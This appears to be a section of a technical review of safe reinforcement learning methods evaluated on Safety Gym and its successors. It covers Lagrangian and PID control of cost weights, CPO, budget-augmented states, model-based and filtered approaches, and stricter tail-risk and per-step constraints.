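If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, so increasing λ lowers the score without bound. For a policy within the limit, the minimum score is just the reward, reached at λ = 0. The policy with the highest minimum score is therefore the best feasible policy.

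An algorithm can't work with an infinite weight, so it moves λ a little after each batch of episodes:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + K\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\big).$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy, and $K$ sets how fast the weight reacts. The algorithm then improves the policy by ordinary RL, with reward minus λ times cost as the new reward, and starts again.

An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. The cost limit is 25, $K$ is 0.01, and a weight of 0.3 would hold the cost steady. From one policy to the next, the cost falls by 10 for every 0.1 the weight is above 0.3 and rises by 10 for every 0.1 it is below. The weight starts at 0.1 and the cost at 45.

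| Update | Measured cost | New weight | Cost of the next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0.1 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.3 | 45 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.3 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.5 | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | 0.5 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.5 | 5 |

The second update brings the cost exactly to the limit, but the weight is now 0.5, well above the 0.3 that would hold it there. At the third update there is no excess, so the weight stays at 0.5 and the cost drops to 5. The weight starts to fall only after that, and it falls too far for the same reason it rose too far. Three more updates bring the cost back to 45 and the weight back to 0.1, and the cycle repeats. The average cost over the cycle is 25, so this agent would meet Safety Gym's target for training as a whole, although a third of its policies exceed the limit by 20.

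*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explained the problem in terms of control engineering. The weight is a running total of every past excess, an arrangement engineers call integral control. It keeps growing as long as the cost is over the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit, a quarter of a cycle too late. The delay appeared in DoggoButton1, where cost and weight oscillated throughout training. John Platt and Alan Barr had already shown in 1988 that the method's equations are those of an oscillator, which settles down only with enough damping.

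The choice of $K$ involves a trade-off. The proofs that the method eventually finds the best feasible policy assume that the weight changes more slowly than the policy, but a slowly changing weight allows many violations before it takes full effect. Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), describes another possible remedy, which is to start with a very high weight and let it fall. In the simple Point tasks of 2017, a starting weight of 1,000 kept the agent within the limit but substantially reduced its return. The remedy also fails if the agent learns something new after the weight has fallen. The ant in the Circle task was close to its limit until it learned to run, about 350 updates into training, and then its cost rose faster than the weight could adjust.

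### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) does without a running total and solves a new optimization problem at each update. Let θ stand for the numbers that define the policy network. One update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate three things: how reward responds to small changes in θ (written $g$), how cost responds to them ($b$), and how far the current cost is above the limit ($c = J_c - d$).
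2. Find the change to θ that solves
$$\max_{\theta}\; g^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k) \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta_k)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta_k) \le \delta.$$
3. If no permitted change would bring the predicted cost within the limit, ignore reward and take the step that should reduce cost fastest.
4. Shorten the step, if necessary, until the estimates from the sampled episodes satisfy the constraints.

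The second constraint in step 2 keeps the new policy close to the old one. The matrix $H$ measures how much a change in θ alters the agent's behaviour, and δ is the most alteration allowed. This region of permitted changes is the trust region, and it is there because the predictions are reliable only near the current policy. The solution has the form

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \frac{1}{\mu}\,H^{-1}(g - \nu b),$$

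where μ sets the length of the step. The number ν is a weight on cost, just like λ, but CPO computes it anew each time and then discards it.

CPO came with a guarantee. If the algorithm solves its update problem exactly, the next policy satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε is the largest difference that the new policy's choice of action makes, in any state, to the expected future cost. In the 2017 experiments δ was 0.01 and γ was 0.995, which makes the last term about 5,600 times ε. Even if ε were only 0.01, the guarantee would permit an excess of 56, in tests whose limits were between 0.1 and 10. The bound supports the design of the algorithm, but it is far too loose to assure anyone that a particular policy will stay within its limit.

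The practical algorithm adds further errors. It estimates future cost from the states that the old policy visited, although the new policy will visit somewhat different states. It also treats the effect of each change as linear and works from a limited number of episodes. Achiam notes that in the Safety Gym tests, CPO's predicted cost appeared to stay within the limit even while the true cost exceeded it. He concluded that the optimization was working but the prediction was wrong.

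If every prediction is 10 too low, a policy that CPO picks with a predicted cost of 25 will have an actual cost of 35. The next update is meant to reduce the cost by 10, but the same error leaves it at 35. A Lagrangian method would keep raising its weight on the cost until the cost came down.

### How the 2019 results redirected CPO's inventor

Achiam's thesis presents his work on safety in chronological order, so readers can follow how his opinion of CPO and the Lagrangian method changed. In the chapter on CPO, he writes that the main drawback of the Lagrangian method is that it adapts too slowly to prevent violations. In the next chapter, he introduces Safety Gym and reports that the new results contradict the earlier ones. In the chapter after that, he returns to the Lagrangian method and tries to give it CPO's speed without CPO's approximation errors. He writes that the benchmark showed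 him the limits of CPO and "inspires us to press in a different direction."

The published record supports the thesis's account of these projects as one continuous story, though a thesis author has reason to make separate projects look connected. In their 2020 paper, Stooke and colleagues already cited the Safety Gym comparison as a reason to improve the Lagrangian method instead of building on CPO, which was slower to compute and more complicated.

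It's less certain that abandoning CPO was the right decision. CPO failed in 2019 without the safety margin that had helped it in 2017, and the experiments that followed compared the improved Lagrangian method with the plain one and with unconstrained PPO, not with CPO. The Safety Gym results showed that Achiam's first comparison did not hold in general, but they left open whether someone could have repaired CPO.

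### PID Lagrangian control

Stooke and colleagues borrowed their repair from the PID controller, one of the most common devices in engineering. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms that make up the weight on cost:

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\big).$$

- $\Delta_k = J_c(\pi_k) - d$ is the present excess.
- $I_k = \max(0,\, I_{k-1} + \Delta_k)$ is the running total of past excesses.
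- $\partial_k = \max(0,\, J_c(\pi_k) - J_c(\pi_{k-1}))$ is the latest rise in cost, and it is zero if the cost fell.

With $K_P$ and $K_D$ set to zero, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method. The proportional term raises the weight as soon as there is an excess and drops to zero when the excess is gone. If $K_P$ is 0.01 in the example above, the excess of 20 at the first update raises the integral part from 0.1 to 0.3, as before, and the proportional part adds 0.2. The weight is immediately 0.5, and the cost falls from 45 to 25. At the second update the excess is zero, so the proportional part disappears, and the remaining weight of 0.3 holds the cost at 25. Real training never settles this neatly because the cost estimates are noisy, and the researchers had to smooth the new terms over many updates.

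The derivative term acts before the cost exceeds its limit. If the cost climbs from 10 to 20 under a limit of 25, the excess is still negative, but the rise of 10 already adds to the weight. In one PointGoal1 experiment, the researchers raised the limit from 10 to 35 halfway through training. With the derivative term, the cost rose more gradually towards the new limit and overshot it by less.

The main experiments covered four Safety Gym environments, with four training runs for each setting. In all four environments, the proportional term reduced the total excess over a wide range of $K_I$ values, so users could choose $K_I$ less carefully. A high $K_I$ could suppress the oscillations without a proportional term, but it also lowered the return. At such values the weight swung between extremes, so for much of the time the agent was learning only about reward or only about cost. In DoggoGoal2,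 adding the proportional term produced combinations of high return and low excess that the plain method did not reach at any setting the researchers tried.

These experiments are good evidence that PID control improves on the plain Lagrangian method, because the two versions differed only in the added terms. They are weaker evidence for the claim of a new state of the art on Safety Gym. Of the four main comparisons, only PointGoal1 used the 2019 limit of 25. The limit was 50 in CarButton1 and DoggoGoal2, and 200 in DoggoButton1, which let an agent act unsafely a fifth of the time. The policy network also had a memory, which the 2019 networks lacked. The researchers summed only the cost above the limit, a measure that Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, had rejected a few months earlier in favour of the cost rate. Doggo learned to earn reward under these constraints, which it had largely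 failed to do with the Lagrangian methods in 2019, but the looser limits may account for much of the difference.

In the same paper, Stooke and colleagues also addressed the long-standing problem of reward scale. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the right weight on cost also grows tenfold, and every controller setting has to change with it. They rescaled the cost term at each update so that, at a weight of 1, reward and cost influenced the policy equally. In PointGoal1, training then looked nearly the same whether rewards were a tenth or ten times their normal size.

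The proportional term had a precedent in the quadratic penalty method, a technique from 1969. Achiam shows in the thesis that combining this method with the ordinary Lagrangian update leads to the same rule. The control perspective made the rule easy to apply in deep RL and added the derivative term.

### Putting the remaining budget in the state

All the methods so far adjust the policy between batches of episodes. Within an episode, the policy can't account for the cost the agent has already accumulated. A robot that has spent 24 steps in hazards behaves just like one in the same position that has spent none, although the first has almost used up its allowance of 25.

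Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, added the remaining budget to the observation. It starts at the limit and shrinks with every cost:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c},$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. Without discounting, this is simple subtraction: after ten unsafe steps, a budget of 25 has shrunk to 15. With a discount factor of 0.99, one unsafe step takes the budget from 25 to 24 / 0.99, or about 24.2. The division is there because later costs count for less, so the same budget covers slightly more of them.

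The second change is to the objective. The agent receives its normal reward until the budget becomes negative, then receives a large fixed penalty at every step instead. No separate constraint remains, so any standard RL algorithm can train the policy. Sootla and colleagues implemented the method as a wrapper around the environment and used it with five algorithms, including PPO and TRPO.

This is stricter than a limit on the average, because the new objective penalizes every episode that goes over 25. In theory the penalty is infinite, so the best policy stays within budget with probability one. In practice the designer picks a finite number. This brings back the fixed penalty, but it is easier to set because it applies only after the budget is gone. It has to be large enough, rather than fall inside a narrow and unknown range. Sootla and colleagues proved that the solution approaches the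 infinite-penalty solution as the penalty grows.

The guarantee covers only the best policy, so an agent that starts from nothing still has to exceed its budget many times before it learns the consequences. Sootla and colleagues reported that their versions could outperform leading alternatives where satisfying the constraint was very important, which is a narrower claim than better performance overall. Because their method includes the budget in the input, a policy trained with many different budgets can also follow a new limit without retraining.

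A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), tried to reduce violations during training by changing the starting budget as the agent learned. One of its two algorithms did this with a proportional-integral controller, much like the one Stooke and colleagues had applied to the weight on cost. The paper considered the most successful approaches at the time to be PID Lagrangian control and LAMBDA, the agent that As and colleagues had trained in a learned simulation.

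### Learning from imagined experience

PPO, TRPO and CPO use each batch of experience for one round of learning and then discard it. Model-based methods keep the data and use it to train a second network, the model, to predict what will happen next. The agent alternates between acting in the environment, which provides data to improve the model, and practising inside the model, where it can enter any number of imaginary hazards without entering any in the environment itself.

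The model may be wrong, especially about situations the agent has rarely seen. If it underestimates the danger of a route, an agent that practices inside it will learn to take that route. A common remedy is to train several models on the same data. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement indicates how far to trust them. A cautious agent then plans for the worst of the plausible models. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that finding the true worst case is usually intractable, so earlier methods, including LAMBDA, approximated it with rules of thumb and lost their theoretical guarantees. LAMBDA nevertheless met the cost limit in all six SG6 environments.

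### Results from 2025 and 2026

Work without models has continued too. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, started from the observation that training is often unstable near the cost limit. They argued that most penalty methods act only after a violation, which makes for an abrupt change at the boundary. Their algorithm, IP3O, gives the agent a small bonus for staying below the limit and turns the bonus smoothly into a penalty above it. It minimizes

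$$L = L_r + \eta\, f(x), \qquad f(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha} - 1) & \text{if } x < 0, \end{cases}$$

where $L_r$ is the usual PPO loss for reward, $x$ is the predicted cost minus the limit, and η is a fixed number, 20 in their experiments. Below the limit, $f$ is negative and levels off at −α. The levelling off is deliberate. If the bonus kept growing, an agent could do well by staying far from every hazard and never reaching a goal.

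The experiments on the Goal and Button tasks in Safety Gymnasium set α to 0.1 and the limit to 25. If $x$ is counted in unsafe steps, as in the formula, the bonus reaches 99% of its maximum only half a step below the limit, and extra caution beyond that adds almost nothing to the bonus. That margin is tiny compared with the noise in the estimates. The listed settings give 5,000 steps per update, or five episodes, and if single episodes vary by 40 unsafe steps around the average, the average of five will typically be off by about 18.

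The reported results fit this arithmetic. Hazra and colleagues write that IP3O kept to the limits more consistently than the other methods while earning competitive or higher rewards. But they also write that its policies frequently violated the constraint, which they attribute to the low α, and that its violations on these tasks were slightly above those of the best method. Under Safety Gym's original ranking rule, high reward can't make up for a final policy that exceeds the limit. The paper gives these results only in graphs, so the size of the gains is hard to judge. On other tasks, where they used a larger α, IP3O had the lowest violations overall.

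IP3O does not settle how large the penalty weight η should be, a problem the Lagrangian method was meant to solve. One of the paper's theorems holds only if η is at least as large as the ideal Lagrange multiplier, which is unknown before training. According to the appendix, the bonus also keeps pushing cost down after the limit is met, which sacrifices some reward. IP3O was not the first method to act before a violation, since the derivative term in PID control already did so.

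Small differences between such methods should be treated with caution. Achiam recalls an example from another branch of RL, which studies bonuses that encourage agents to explore. A series of papers had each reported an improvement, but a 2019 comparison on more equal terms found that the newer methods did no better than an older one. He suspected that most of the apparent progress came from better tuning.

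Vignola and colleagues tackled the weak point of model-based methods. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws a fixed number of sample models rather than searching for the worst plausible one, and accepts a policy only if the predicted cost is within the limit in every sample. If the limit is 25 and five models predict costs of 12, 15, 18, 22 and 31 for a policy, an agent that relied on the mean of 19.6 would accept it. SBSRL would reject it because the fifth prediction exceeds the limit.

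A rule this strict could keep an agent from ever trying anything new. SBSRL therefore adds a second constraint that requires each policy to pass through enough situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. If the most rewarding safe policy already does this, the constraint has no effect. Once no safe policy can satisfy it, little is left to learn and exploration stops.

Vignola and colleagues proved that when the model is a Gaussian process, with high probability every policy during training keeps its expected cost within the limit. The proof assumes that the designer starts with a roughly correct model, knows a bound on its error, and has at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. Gaussian processes become too slow with large datasets, so the researchers used five neural networks for harder tasks, and the proof does not apply to these networks.

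The neural version of SBSRL was tested on tasks from Safety Gym and another benchmark, RWRL, with 25 runs per task. It stayed within the limit throughout training on every task, while MBPO, a model-based algorithm without extra caution, exceeded it on some. SBSRL also earned more reward than the safe methods it was compared with. This is a better safety record during training than any in the 2019 tests, but the agents had first learned from stored data collected by another, possibly unsafe, policy. The results do not include any harm done in collecting that data.

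The researchers also trained a remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a target behind a barrier of tyres. They first used a safe but mediocre policy to collect 25,000 steps of data, about seven minutes of driving at 60 steps per second. The car then practised for 75 episodes, improved on the first policy and kept its collision costs within the limit. At that rate, the ten million steps of a 2019 Point or Car run would take 46 hours. The experiment had only three runs on one task, but it involved exploration by a real machine, the purpose for which Ray and colleagues had wanted constrained RL.

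### Which advances depended on Safety Gym

PID Lagrangian control is the method most clearly influenced by the benchmark. The 2019 comparison gave Stooke and colleagues a reason to return to the Lagrangian method, and they found that it oscillated or overshot in most of the Safety Gym environments. They then used a technique from control engineering to solve this problem.

The evidence suggests that Safety Gym served mostly as a testing ground for the other methods. Sootla and colleagues traced the idea of including a budget in the state to a 2005 control theory paper, and they justified it by the information a policy needs rather than by any algorithm's scores. They also benefited from the work on Safety Gym, in which they say Ray and colleagues introduced the first Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. These gave later researchers standard methods to compare with their own.

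Model-based methods are a harder case because Ray and colleagues had explicitly recommended them. But researchers were already combining learned models with safe control before Safety Gym existed. Vignola and colleagues cite such work from 2018, and their own algorithm grew out of that line of work. They put their Safety Gym results in an appendix and used the main text for results on a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and the race car.

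IP3O is indirectly connected to Safety Gym. Hazra and colleagues proposed its new penalty partly because Lagrangian methods are unstable, citing the 2020 paper by Stooke and colleagues for the claim that these methods oscillate and violate their limits. That paper had documented the weakness on Safety Gym's tasks, and five years later it was still a reason to design new algorithms.

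## What a good benchmark score does not guarantee

Safety Gym's usual limit of 25 applies to the average cost of an episode, so a policy can meet it despite rare disasters. A policy that spends exactly 25 steps in hazards in every episode meets the limit, but so does one that spends none in 19 episodes out of 20 and 500 in the twentieth.

| Measure | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
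| Average cost per episode | 25 | 25 |
| Episodes that cost more than 25 | None | 5% |
| Average cost of the worst 10% of episodes | 25 | 250 |
| Episodes with at least one unsafe step | 100% | 5% |

Both policies meet the limit exactly. A Lagrangian method does not push either one to change, because its weight on cost responds only to the average, as Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*.

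Which policy is more dangerous depends on what an unsafe step represents. If each one wears down the robot's wheels a little, the policies are equally bad. If 500 unsafe steps in a row mean that the robot has pinned someone against a wall, the erratic policy is far worse. But if a single unsafe step is a fatal collision, the steady policy is worse, since it has one in every episode.

A short test can also miss the problem. About 60% of the time, a run of ten episodes with the erratic policy includes no bad episode, so the measured cost is zero.

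### How bad the worst episodes are

Tetteh and Fleming trained five standard algorithms on navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, Safety Gym's successor, and ran each final policy for 100 episodes. Besides the average cost, they reported the average over the ten most costly episodes. Statisticians call this measure conditional value at risk, or CVaR. The results for PointGoal1, from three or four training runs per algorithm, were:

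| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS, a relative of CPO | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses old experience. On two harder tasks, the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost between 246 and 455, up to 18 times the limit.

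These figures are alarming, but most of the problem was already visible in the averages. Eight of the nine results in the study also exceeded the ordinary limit on average cost. Only CPO on PointGoal1 looked safe on average but was unsafe, with the worst tenth of episodes contributing almost three quarters of the total cost.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to reduce the cost of the worst episodes on PointGoal1 and PointButton1. In 38 training runs, they tested four kinds of stricter method, including penalties based on CVaR and adding the remaining cost budget to the agent's observation, as in Sauté RL. As the methods restricted cost more strongly, the return fell towards zero, yet the worst tenth of episodes on PointGoal1 still had an average cost above about 130.

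Results were different for running tasks with a speed limit. For the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Hopper, several methods brought the worst episodes within the limit and still earned a good return. One was simply a Lagrangian method trained with a lower limit. The researchers did not isolate the cause, but their explanation is that a running robot can often be safe and fast in the same episode, whereas safe episodes in the navigation tasks were either rare or earned little.

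### Stricter constraints and what they require

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write a safety constraint. The table shows the main types and the limit on CVaR. $C$ is the total cost of an episode, and $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$.

| Type of limit | Condition | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
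| Average | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$ | A cost limit |
| Worst cases | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) \le d$ | A cost limit, and the share α of episodes that count as the worst |
| Chance constraint | $P(\text{any unsafe state in the episode}) \le \delta$ | A set of unsafe states and an acceptable probability |
| Every episode | $P(C \le d) = 1$ | A cost limit, and a record of the cost so far |
| Every step | $c_t \le w$ at every step, with probability 1 | A limit for a single step and, for a guarantee, usually a model of the system or a policy already known to be safe |

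A limit on CVaR is stricter than one on the average but still allows rare episodes with very high costs. With α = 0.1 and $d$ = 25, at least 90% of episodes must have a cost of 25 or less. One episode in a hundred may have a cost of 250, provided the other nine of the worst ten have a cost of zero. How strict the limit is depends heavily on α. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes that at α = 1, the constraint is the same as a limit on the average.

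A chance constraint ignores the amount of cost and limits the probability that anything unsafe happens during an episode. Wachi and colleagues relate it to the average through a standard inequality:

$$P(\text{any unsafe step}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

The probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is at most the average number of unsafe steps per episode. A designer who wants that probability to be at most 1% can therefore use an ordinary constrained algorithm with a limit of 0.01. The usual limit of 25 implies nothing about the probability, since no probability exceeds 1. But a limit of 0.01 can be much stricter than necessary. If each accident lasts 20 steps, an average of 0.01 unsafe steps means an accident in only one episode out of 2,000, although the designer would have accepted one in 100.

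Working with the probability directly requires a lot of data, because the agent has to estimate the frequency of rare events. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound on constraint violations that holds throughout training without a model of the environment. For the bound to hold over 500 updates with 95% probability, and for the estimated chance of a collision to be accurate to one percentage point, their formula requires about 200,000 episodes before every update. The Point and Car agents in the 2019 tests ran 30 episodes per update. The agent also has to estimate how changes to the policy affect the chance of a collision, which takes even more episodes.

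A limit on the total damage in every episode requires memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a very small problem. At each step the agent can go left, which earns reward and causes one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If no episode may exceed 25 units, the best plan is to go left 25 times and then right. An agent without memory can't follow this plan, because its situation looks the same at every step. It can meet an average limit of 25 by going left with probability 25/26, but then more than 13% of its episodes cause over 50 units of damage. Castellano and colleagues proved that adding the remaining budget to the agent's state, as Sauté RL does, is enough to solve the problem.

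Limits that apply at every step, often called state-wise constraints, suit rules for which an average makes no sense. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only above a stable surface. Dropping the glass once is irreversible, however careful the robot was before. The paper distinguishes methods that aim for a safe policy at the end of training from those that keep every policy safe during training. The second kind generally relies on extra knowledge, such as the equations of motion, an accurate simulator, or an initial policy known to be safe.

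Wachi and colleagues observe that requiring constraints to hold with probability one usually gives more safety and less reward. Their survey lists no theoretical guarantee of safety, during training or afterwards, for CPO, the two Lagrangian baselines or PID Lagrangian control.

### Measuring how long violations last

Safety Gym's cost rate counts unsafe steps during training but not how they are grouped. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure that separates long violations from occasional ones, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. They illustrate it with two paths of similar total cost. One path crosses an unsafe region for eight steps in a row, and the other repeatedly touches its edge, for at most three steps at a time. The calculation is:

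1. In each training episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. Take the highest of these values in each batch of episodes.
3. Average the results separately for the first, middle and last third of training.

For the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the researchers averaged only the worst 10% of batches. They also built a small test task, Circle2D, in which an agent tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle in episodes of 50 steps. They compared five algorithms, with three training runs for each. The cost rate and EMCC sometimes disagreed:

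| Task | Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC by third of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D, level 3 | CPO | 0.11 | 0.47, 0.31, 0.20 |
| Circle2D, level 3 | WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56, 0.57, 0.50 |
| PointCircle1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.83, 0.77, 0.58 |
| PointCircle1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.21 |

WCSAC is a version of SAC that limits the average cost of the worst outcomes (CVaR) instead of the average cost over all outcomes. On Circle2D, it had the same cost rate as CPO but still spent long stretches in the forbidden region at the end of training. On PointCircle1, SAC-Lagrangian took almost twice as many unsafe steps as TRPO-Lagrangian, but in shorter stretches.

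The PointCircle1 comparison is biased against TRPO-Lagrangian because the second step of the calculation takes the highest value in a batch, and a batch contained 20 episodes for TRPO-Lagrangian but only one for SAC-Lagrangian. The maximum of 20 values tends to be higher than a single value, so TRPO-Lagrangian would have scored worse even if the two had behaved identically. CPO was at the same disadvantage against WCSAC on Circle2D, with ten episodes per batch, but still scored better, which makes that result more credible.

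A low EMCC doesn't show that a policy is safe. At levels 1 to 3 of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the forbidden region. Its final cost was about 9, nearly twice the limit of 5, but because the crossing was quick, its EMCC late in training was the lowest of the five algorithms. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

### A cost limit of zero

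*SB-TRPO*, a December 2025 paper by Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, argues for setting the cost limit to zero when any unsafe step would be a catastrophe, and explains why older algorithms handle that limit badly. The measured cost can never fall below a limit of zero, so the Lagrangian weight can only rise. CPO may spend much of its training on updates that ignore reward.

The new algorithm, also called SB-TRPO, requires only part of the possible improvement in safety at each update. It solves

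$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big),$$

where $\pi$ must also stay close to the current policy $\pi_k$, and $c_k^*$ is the lowest cost of any policy that close. The researchers set β to 0.75. If the current cost is 40 and the best nearby policy would cost 32, the next policy must cost at most 34, and among those that do, the algorithm picks the one with the highest reward. At β = 1 the rule behaves like CPO.

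Wagner and his co-authors proved that for β below 1, these updates approach the lowest achievable cost and the highest reward possible at that cost. The proof assumes a finite number of states and exact solutions. The practical version approximates each update by mixing the best step for reward with the best step for cost.

The experiments compared the new algorithm with ten existing ones, all with a limit of zero, for 20 million steps and with five runs each. Safety probability is the share of episodes without an unsafe step. Safe reward is the average return with unsafe episodes counted as zero.

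| Algorithm | CarCircle2: safety probability / safe reward | PointGoal2: safety probability / safe reward | CarGoal2: safety probability / safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 0.99 / 7.5 | 0.68 / 1.6 | 0.66 / 1.4 |
| CPO | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.86 / −1.3 | 0.82 / −0.73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 / 11 | 0.79 / 0.09 | 0.75 / 0.23 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.86 / 7.5 | 0.47 / 1.3 | 0.45 / 1.2 |

SB-TRPO balanced reward and safety better than the other methods on the Goal tasks, but its policy was still not safe. In PointGoal2, almost a third of its episodes included an unsafe step. Its average cost there was 18, so it would have met the usual limit of 25. CPO was safe more often, but its reward was negative, so a robot that never moved would have done better on both safety and reward.

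*SB-TRPO* also reran the older algorithms with a limit of 15. On the easier tasks, they became much less safe and earned little extra reward. On the harder ones, reward rose modestly but safety clearly declined. This supports the complaint that a positive limit encourages algorithms to use it up. The paper considers only the safety of the finished policy and assumes that training happens where accidents do no harm. Because no method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, it recommends adding safeguards when the policy is in use.

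### Correcting actions before the agent takes them

A safety filter sits between the policy and the robot, checks each proposed action, and replaces any that could lead to an accident. Shielding, a closely related technique, traditionally works on a simplified version of the environment with a finite number of states.

A safety filter has to account for more than the next step. A car that needs three metres to brake and is two metres from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the crash. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from the largest set of states in which the agent can remain safe forever, written Ω*. An action is safe if every state it might lead to is also in Ω*. A perfect filter leaves every safe action alone and replaces every other action with a safe one.

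Researchers had often assumed that such interference must hurt learning. Oh and colleagues proved in October 2025 that a perfect filter doesn't lower the performance an agent can eventually reach. Their theorem has three parts:

- However the agent explores, it never leaves Ω* during training.
- Any RL algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place.
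- If a policy's return with the filter is within ε of the best possible, then the policy and filter together never fail, and their return is within ε of that of the best policy that never fails.

The last part of the theorem follows from the definition of the filter, which lets through exactly the safe actions. Learning with the filter therefore has the same best solution as choosing among safe policies. That solution is best only among safe policies, since an unsafe one may still get more reward. The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly the agent learns.

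The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts inside Ω*, that the environment's behaviour and the rewards don't change over time, and that rewards are bounded. The filter assumption is the hardest to meet. The experiments used two filters, both built from a fallback policy that avoids accidents and a network that estimates how safe each state is, which were trained with RL. The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and it allows the action only if the car can stop without an accident.

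They tested the rollout filter and the value-based filter with the Car robot on simplified Goal and Circle tasks, in which the walls and pillars never move and touching one ends the episode. They trained the filtered agents with SAC and compared them with unfiltered SAC and CPO, running each method five times. The rollout filter allowed no violations during training in either task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. The filtered agents' final returns matched or exceeded those of unfiltered SAC. CPO's returns were much lower after 100,000 training steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, although it caught up on Goal with longer training.

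The comparison with CPO is weak evidence about filtering itself, because SAC generally learns from fewer steps than CPO. Plain SAC is the better comparison, and it shows that the filter prevented accidents without lowering the final return. However, the violation counts cover only the agent's training and leave out the two million steps for which the fallback policy had already trained in the simulator, 20 times the number allotted for Goal. The rollout filter also relied on a stationary car being safe, which would not hold if a moving obstacle such as a gremlin could drive into the car.

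Learned shields have been less reliable on the original PointGoal1, whose layout changes every episode. In *RECREG* (2026), an unconstrained agent earned a return of 22.2 with a violation rate of 0.056. A shield that switches control to a recovery policy cut the violation rate to 0.005 but lowered the return to 17.3. An agent trained with a version of the Lagrangian method had a return of 19.1 and a violation rate of 0.011.

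### The dispute over guarantees

Many researchers in safe control think that statistical safety is the wrong goal for dangerous machines. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that hard guarantees are necessary wherever a failure would be disastrous, as with self-driving cars, robots working beside people, and energy grids. An agent with a soft constraint may try any action while it learns, and may still take an unsafe one after training. They propose verifying actions with a model that covers everything the real system might do, including measurement errors and disturbances.

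One study compared three ways to use a check that identifies unsafe actions: replacing an unsafe action, moving it to the nearest safe one, or letting the agent choose only among safe actions. In tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, all three kept the system safe throughout. Replacement performed best on average across five RL algorithms, and agents did better when they lost some reward each time the check intervened.

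The main objection is that someone has to supply the model. Krasowski and colleagues concede that their approach does not apply without one, and they describe not needing a model as the main advantage of soft constraints. Even with a model, finding the safe set can be impractical. Oh and colleagues write that the exact calculation does not scale beyond six continuous dimensions. A grid with only ten values per dimension has a million cells in six dimensions and $10^{40}$ in forty, and Safety-Gymnasium's observations have more than forty. Because of this limit, Oh and colleagues had to learn their fallback policy from experience.

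A guarantee is also only as good as its definition of safety, just as a cost limit is only as good as the cost function. Engineers often prove something weaker than the absence of accidents. They might prove, for instance, that a self-driving car will not be at fault in an accident, but another driver could still hit it.

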